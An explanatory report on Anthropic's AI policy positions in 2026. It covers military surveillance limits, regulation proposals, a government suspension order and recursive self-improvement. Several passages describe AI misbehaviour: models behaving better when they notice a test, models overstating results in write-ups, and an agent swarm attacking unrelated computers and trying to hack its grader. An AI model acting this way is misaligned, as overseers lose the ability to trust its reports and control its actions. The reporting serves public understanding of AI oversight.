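Amodei does not think a contract limited to lawful uses is enough to keep Anthropic from helping with mass surveillance, even if the Pentagon doesn't want to conduct it. The law allows the government to buy data that Americans share with private companies and analyse it in bulk. He told the Pentagon that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address".

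Suppose a nurse has a weather app that sells her phone's location under a random number instead of her name. The phone spends its nights on a street where 200 adults live and its working days at a hospital that employs one in 200 of the city's adults. If living on that street and working at the hospital are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit is

200 × 1/200 = 1

and a list of residents and their employers supplies the name. The same location records include three visits to a fertility clinic, two evenings at a union office and an afternoon at a demonstration. Shopping records from another company show that she has stopped buying wine. Few people would mind a stranger knowing any one of these facts about an unnamed phone. Together they suggest that a particular nurse is trying to have a child, organising her colleagues and opposing the government. Some of this may be wrong, since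 she could have been driving a friend to the clinic, but she can't correct a profile she doesn't know about.

Human analysts could have compiled these profiles years ago, but if each took a day, a city of a million adults would keep 4,000 analysts busy for a year. At a dollar per profile, an AI could do it for $1 million. Labour costs once protected people where the law didn't, and AI removes that protection even if the law stays the same.

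An official could therefore sincerely promise to obey the law and still buy the nurse's records, which is a good reason not to rely on the words "all lawful uses". It gives less support for relying on Anthropic instead, because the government can take the same data to another developer. By late February, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply the military's new network. Only Congress can set a rule for all these developers, and Amodei told The Economist that it needed to "step up".

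### Critics who find the limits too weak

Anthropic's exclusions protect only Americans from mass surveillance, and they allow Claude to help kill people as long as a human is involved. They also don't require military operations to be legal. Nonzero argues that the attack on Venezuela plainly violated international law and that admirers were wrong to think Anthropic had objected to it. It also argues that Amodei's dislike of authoritarian governments makes him too comfortable with using force against them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records obtained through a lawsuit to describe close ties between the military and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

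Scientific American asked whether a company's ethical limits can hold once its models run inside classified networks. Anthropic's evidence in court suggests they might not. The exclusions exist only in a contract, and Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude to do. This helped persuade Lin that Anthropic couldn't interfere with operations, but it also means Anthropic would probably learn of a violation only if somebody leaked it.

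The war with Iran showed how much the exclusions permit. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

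Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

Human approval can be a weak safeguard at that speed. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, so ten officers working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each. Planners may well have examined many of the targets before the war. But if an old record lists a school as a military building, an officer who checks the target against the same record will approve it.

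### The safeguards in Amodei's June essay

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes laws that would apply to every developer. One would close the loophole that lets the government buy bulk data for domestic surveillance. This would do more for the nurse than Anthropic's exclusion, because it would cut off the data no matter which model the government used.

He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including in police work. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an illegal order to fire on a crowd, but a fleet of drones might obey it. For use abroad, he wants courts, legislators and senior commanders to hold authority over such weapons. A judge or legal panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority.

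A switch held by a judge would address Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives" better than a company's terms of service do, although an enemy might try to trigger it with a forged order. Training weapons to refuse illegitimate orders would be harder to reconcile with the September ruling. If a developer's motives don't matter, training a model to refuse some orders could arguably count as manipulating it to "deny" its function. Congress would probably also have to amend the 2018 law.

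Amodei's last proposal would give anyone the government sues, fines or otherwise acts against a right to AI at least as capable as the government's in the same case. If a tax office used a top model to search ten years of a shopkeeper's accounts for mistakes, the shopkeeper could use an equally good one to check the results. The principle resembles the right to a lawyer, but Amodei doesn't say who would pay for the AI.

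## Regulating AI like cars and aircraft

Amodei wants laws to restrain both AI companies and the government. In April he compared AI to cars and aircraft, but American law treats those two very differently, so the comparison leaves open how strict he wants the rules to be.

### Recalls and certificates

An American carmaker doesn't need permission to sell a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes standards that set, for example, how quickly a car must stop and how much force a dummy's chest may take in a crash. The manufacturer certifies that its own car complies, and NHTSA later buys some cars and checks them. If a car violates a standard or has a dangerous defect, the manufacturer has to notify the owners and fix it for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses.

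An aircraft manufacturer has to convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a design is safe before the FAA will certify it. The two agree on how to prove the design safe, and the FAA follows the tests. Certification can take five to nine years. The FAA can still ground an aircraft after certifying it, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. It let the 737 MAX fly again 20 months later.

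A car can stay on the road until somebody shows that it is dangerous, but a manufacturer must show that an airliner is safe before it can carry passengers.

### From seat belts to blocked releases

In April Amodei's ideas were closer to the car system. Lapshin and Kotova report that he wanted mandatory assessments of AI models, with standards comparable to checking whether a car has brakes, airbags and seat belts. He suggested that the Frontier Model Forum set the standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, so developers would help write the standards for their own products, whereas a government agency writes them for cars.

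When Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June, he named the FAA as his model for regulating AI. Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Mythos Preview convinced him that it was time for binding rules.

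| Proposal | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|
| An industry-backed body sets standards (April) | Car standards, but without a government author |
| Outside experts test every model above a compute threshold (June) | Aircraft certification |
| The government can block a release (June) | Aircraft certification |
| The government can reverse a release (June) | Car recalls and aircraft groundings |
| Developers promptly report safety incidents (June) | Both systems |
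| Developers protect model parameters from theft (June) | Neither; closer to the rules for nuclear material |

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only because of these risks, or "in a narrow way," as Amodei put it in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). Even so, the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

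### One model's path through the procedure

Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework alongside the essay. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Imagine a company with $2 billion of AI revenue that trains a model called Heron, with 400 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, that takes

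6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

so the law covers Heron. The company has already published a safety framework and named an executive who is responsible for it. It tests Heron for the four risks and finds that the model could help a biology student make a dangerous virus. It adds filters and releases Heron in March, together with a system card, a document that summarises the tests and their results. Nobody outside the company has to approve the release.

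In June the company publishes a risk report, as it must at least every six months. An independent evaluator reads the full version, tries Heron and questions the company. In August the evaluator publishes a review, concluding that patient users can get past the filters and that the remaining risk of a catastrophe is significant.

That finding allows a government agency to seek a fine, a ban on the company's next models until it fixes the problem or, in an extreme case, limits on access to Heron. Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency. One would make the agency go to court for any of these remedies, with a temporary order available if a catastrophe were imminent. Another would let it act only on specific failings, such as a missing report, a biased evaluator or a finding like the one about Heron, and not on its own opinion of the risk.

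If someone had stolen Heron's parameters in May, the company would have had 15 days after discovering the theft to report it.

This procedure is much more like the car system than Amodei's essay suggests. Heron was on sale for five months before an outsider published a verdict. Anthropic argues for the lighter procedure on the grounds that there are too few qualified evaluators and that an agency could abuse broad powers. It suggests that governments could start with light rules and tighten them later.

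Speed is another reason. Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 within about three months. If approval took a year, a model would be several generations old when it went on sale. An aircraft-style law for AI would need tests that take only weeks and evaluators who could start before a model was finished.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A crash test measures a failure that engineers already understand, so they can choose a speed, a wall and a dummy. An AI evaluator has to look for abilities that the developer may not know about. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who makes 200 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it. Users who make a million attempts will see it about 1,000 times.

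A fixed list of tests can also misdirect effort. In a footnote, Amodei describes this as a recurring problem with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. Requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the company's compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list.

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test, and a model that behaves better when it notices a test will look safer than it is. Similarly, until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the open road. The equivalent for AI is monitoring how models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

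Recalls can work better for AI models than for cars, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everybody at once, while many car owners ignore recall notices. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. Stolen parameters can't be withdrawn either, which is why the security rules matter so much. A thief can make as many copies of a stolen model as he likes, which he couldn't do with a stolen airliner.

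### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government acted after learning that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

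Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts.

Amodei had just asked for a power to reverse releases, but Anthropic objected when the US government used such a power on Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said the problem was too narrow to justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

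The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so it is hard to judge who was right about the danger. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic says government researchers tested its safeguards before and after it strengthened them, and found them extraordinarily strong.

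Anthropic has the better case on procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the order most likely rested on a 2018 export law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often used this power to stop chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes doubts about whether export law can control who merely uses a model. The FAA, by contrast, published its order grounding the 737 MAX and later published the changes Boeing had to make. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that on the day the Commerce Department lifted its order, it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

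The order showed that the government can get a closed model withdrawn almost immediately. It also showed how easily the government could use such a power against an opponent, since the same administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting. Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled the company out. But that same month, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

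### Objections to Amodei's plan

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Strict rules can protect large companies because much of the cost of compliance is the same regardless of a company's size. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance. Anthropic would spend 0.03% at its third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year.

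Anthropic's framework exempts smaller companies, which answers much of this objection. The company's position on state laws is also hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company seeking protection would probably want a weak national law to replace stricter state ones, and President Trump has urged Congress to pass such a law. Anthropic instead asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026). Anthropic would still gain if the rules mainly burdened competitors just above the exemption threshold.

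A different problem with the exemption is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, in line with Amodei's estimate for training costs. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in two years, which is below Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic therefore suggests reviewing the criteria every year and perhaps adding a threshold based on abilities.

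Others doubt that the tests are good enough to support a law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar plan from OpenAI because its most important requirements rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Anthropic largely concedes that its own plan has this problem, and wants public or pooled money to train and support evaluators. A legal requirement would give people a reason to develop better tests, but until those exist, a weak test could persuade customers that a dangerous model is safe.

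Another objection to the April proposal is that an industry body would be judging its own members. A forum that depends on developers for money would find it hard to set a standard that kept one of their best models off the market. Amodei could reply that these companies have much of the expertise, and that the FAA also relies on manufacturers' employees for some certification work. But that arrangement failed badly with the 737 MAX, and congressional investigators blamed conflicts of interest among Boeing staff acting for the regulator.

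Anthropic's June text is better on this point. It bars evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, and the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Random assignment matters because an evaluator that wants a company to hire it again has a reason to be lenient.

### The law in December 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the government until August to create standard tests for security risks in new models. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a greater role for government, but wanted testing to be mandatory. After the June dispute, Anthropic made a voluntary commitment to give the government early access to its most advanced models and to lend staff and computing power for the tests.

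In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a broad draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about AI's dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

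The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than Anthropic's framework in some ways. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to report on them at least every six months. The verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, but injured people could sue it only for wilful misconduct.

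The bill would also replace the improvised procedure of June 2026. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A final order would have to state its factual basis and the conditions for lifting it. According to Anthropic, the problem with Fable 5 was far below that threshold.

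The bill is weaker in other ways. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly dangerous models could fall outside the law.

In mid-September, Congress was far from agreement and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but did not expect quick action. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

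The states and the European Union have gone further:

| Rules | Status | Training compute | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Power to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | 10^25 FLOP | 15 days | Yes, in extreme cases |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | Yes, in an emergency |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | 15 days | No |
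| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | "Without undue delay" | Yes |

California and New York mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report incidents. Anthropic endorsed the California law but warned that its threshold might not cover some powerful models. The European law goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and it lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or recall a model.

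CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones similar to what companies already do became law. Neither state law would cover Heron, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the European one would if the company sold it in Europe. Even then, the company could release it without waiting for a regulator's approval.

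## AI speeding up AI research, and the call to slow down

Regulators usually deal with a model only when it goes on sale. By then, its developer may have spent weeks or months using it to help build the next one. If AI speeds up AI research, scaling could speed itself up, and progress could become much faster than when Amodei spoke in April.

### From better models to faster research

Much AI research consists of small experiments. A researcher with an idea for filtering training text, for example, writes the code, trains one small model with the filter and one without, and compares their losses. If the filter helps, they try it on a larger model. An AI agent can write much of that code, start the training runs, restart them when they crash and draw the graphs. The company gets a better model sooner, and that model is more useful for the next round of experiments.

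Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, without anyone taking part in the process or understanding it. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon.

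Progress speeds up only if AI's help with research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose AI makes research 20% faster, but the easy ideas are gone and the next improvement takes 20% more work. That improvement then takes as long as the last one.

A shortage of computing power can also hold research back. Suppose a project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend four of them thinking, programming and analysing results, and six waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researchers 25% more productive, their four weeks shrink to 3.2 and the project takes 9.2 weeks. Since

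10 / 9.2 = 1.09

progress is only 9% faster.

| Researchers' productivity | Their work | Experiments | Whole project | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | |
| 25% higher | 3.2 weeks | 6 weeks | 9.2 weeks | 9% |
| Doubled | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 25% |
| Ten times higher | 0.4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 56% |
| Unlimited | 0 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 67% |

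The effect could be even smaller. If the company's chips are already in constant use, finishing the code sooner only means that more experiments wait in the queue. But AI can also design smaller experiments and stop hopeless ones early. If it also cut the six weeks to five, a 25% gain in productivity would make progress 22% faster.

### Amodei's estimates

In February, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei told Patel that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He meant the work as a whole, so the figure should already allow for delays such as waiting for chips. In the ten-week example, researchers would have to become roughly 50 to 70% more productive to speed up the project that much. Amodei gave the figure as his own view, not as a measurement.

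In his June essay, Amodei wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. We can infer little about speed from this, because AI can increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. This claim is much bolder than his February one, and he put no number on it.

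Public measurements give the claim limited support. METR's time horizon was growing about as fast in November as before the summer. The acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's internal index fits the claim better, but the index doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of more computing power or better human ideas.

### What Google and outside researchers found

Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own work and found no significant one, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

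The 88% figure shows that Google was far from full RSI, but it doesn't measure how much time AI saved. A change counts towards it whether an engineer rewrote half the code or only told the model to try again.

At the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave quite a different account, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he did not claim the process runs by itself. Google had released three more Gemini 4 models since Argon, so Kavukcuoglu was partly describing newer work. Both accounts could also be true of the same months. If each improvement takes more research than the last, AI could be contributing a great deal while the overall pace stays level.

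In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could do the inventive part of research. It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over the older method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a company that relied on such research would need people to check it. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method and did not fully solve the task.

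In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions, so the agents could not repeat answers from their training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and companies have since released stronger models. The results are good evidence that AI could not yet replace AI researchers in mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence against Amodei's February estimate, because an agent that only does the engineering can still save researchers weeks of work.

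### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In September Amodei told CBS News that AI's exponential growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down". This is consistent with his April remark that he saw nothing slowing down, because in April he was describing the pace of progress and in September he was saying what companies should do about it. When models improve faster, researchers have less time to make each one safe.

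More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already raised the issue in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes the letter as asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. In September, an Anthropic employee resigned over safety a few days before Amodei published his essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

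Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was recursive self-improvement, which he feared could advance AI faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei wrote that the agents acted like a "fanatically devoted collective" and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also mentioned milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

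Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive people and cheat on tests, so researchers can study how this happens and try to prevent it. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

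His plan has three steps, none of which requires companies to stop training models. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because such agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they could verify compliance.

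Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the proposal within hours, as Wheatley (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call too, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

Rivals can support a joint slowdown more easily than they can slow down alone, because none of them loses its place, but this is also a reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would probably keep its lead.

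### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier company. The law would also impose a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

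Suppose a company finishes a new model on 1 January and needs 120 days to build its successor. Without the rule, the new model can help for all 120 days. With a 90-day wait, the company has to rely on its older model until 1 April, and the new model can help only for the last 30 days. During the wait, researchers can look for signs that the new model is deceptive or would sabotage their work.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce. A company might make many small improvements, none of them large enough to trigger a wait. The same agent might also repair a payroll program and a training program, and only someone inside the company could tell whether it had broken the rule. The speed limit therefore depends heavily on the embedded evaluators.

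In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a wait of 60 to 90 days postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these figures as the medians of very wide ranges. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

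Amodei also suggested two broader ways for the government to control the pace. It could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block the training and use of more capable models until safety caught up. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei is more enthusiastic about blocking models because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

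Lifland prefers limits on computing, and thinks disputes over whether a model is safe enough are very hard to avoid. A limit on computing has another advantage if experiments are the bottleneck. In the ten-week example, even unlimited help from AI would not shorten the six weeks of experiments. With half the computing power, a company would need twelve weeks for them, however capable its AI researchers were. But a limit would also slow safety experiments unless the law exempted them.

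### Six weeks and fourteen days

In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

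Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The six weeks apply only to pretraining, although Johnson's article treats the two measures as one. The company also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*.

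Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both could be right because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose up to six weeks of its lead in releasing one model, but its researchers can keep working on better training methods during those weeks and use them in January. Other companies haven't necessarily stopped either, although OpenAI said on the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

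Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a second measure, which Anthropic is adopting as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. If Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A short wait after every new model can achieve more than a longer delay to a single training run, because it delays the speedup that each model gives to work on the next.

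One reader of the LessWrong post wondered whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and been ready to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators, who include staff from METR, could help settle the question if Anthropic let them publish how it used its chips before and during the delay.

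### Two opposite criticisms

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The waiting period would be an odd way to achieve that, because it applies only to models with significantly greater abilities. It would restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals first, while companies further behind could catch up. The charge is more plausible for other parts of the plan, since a limit on the whole industry's pace could protect Anthropic's lead.

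Other critics think Amodei wants to do far too little. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed that.

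On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among those who signed. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

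They also criticised Anthropic for dropping, in February 2026, its unilateral commitments to pause. Since 2023, Anthropic's voluntary safety policy had committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Time magazine that Anthropic stopping on its own would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

Amodei had answered similar criticism in October by listing decisions that he said Anthropic had made for safety or principle. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), they included holding Mythos back for four months and turning away companies under Chinese state control. In the November essay, Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies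 they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is a good example of the effect he describes.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because he finds even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei concedes.

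The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a law or an agreement with its rivals, but it doesn't replace the promise the company dropped in February. Anthropic chose to wait in November, when it had one of the best models in the world and had just raised tens of billions of dollars. A binding commitment would matter most if Anthropic had fallen behind a rival and its safeguards still weren't ready.
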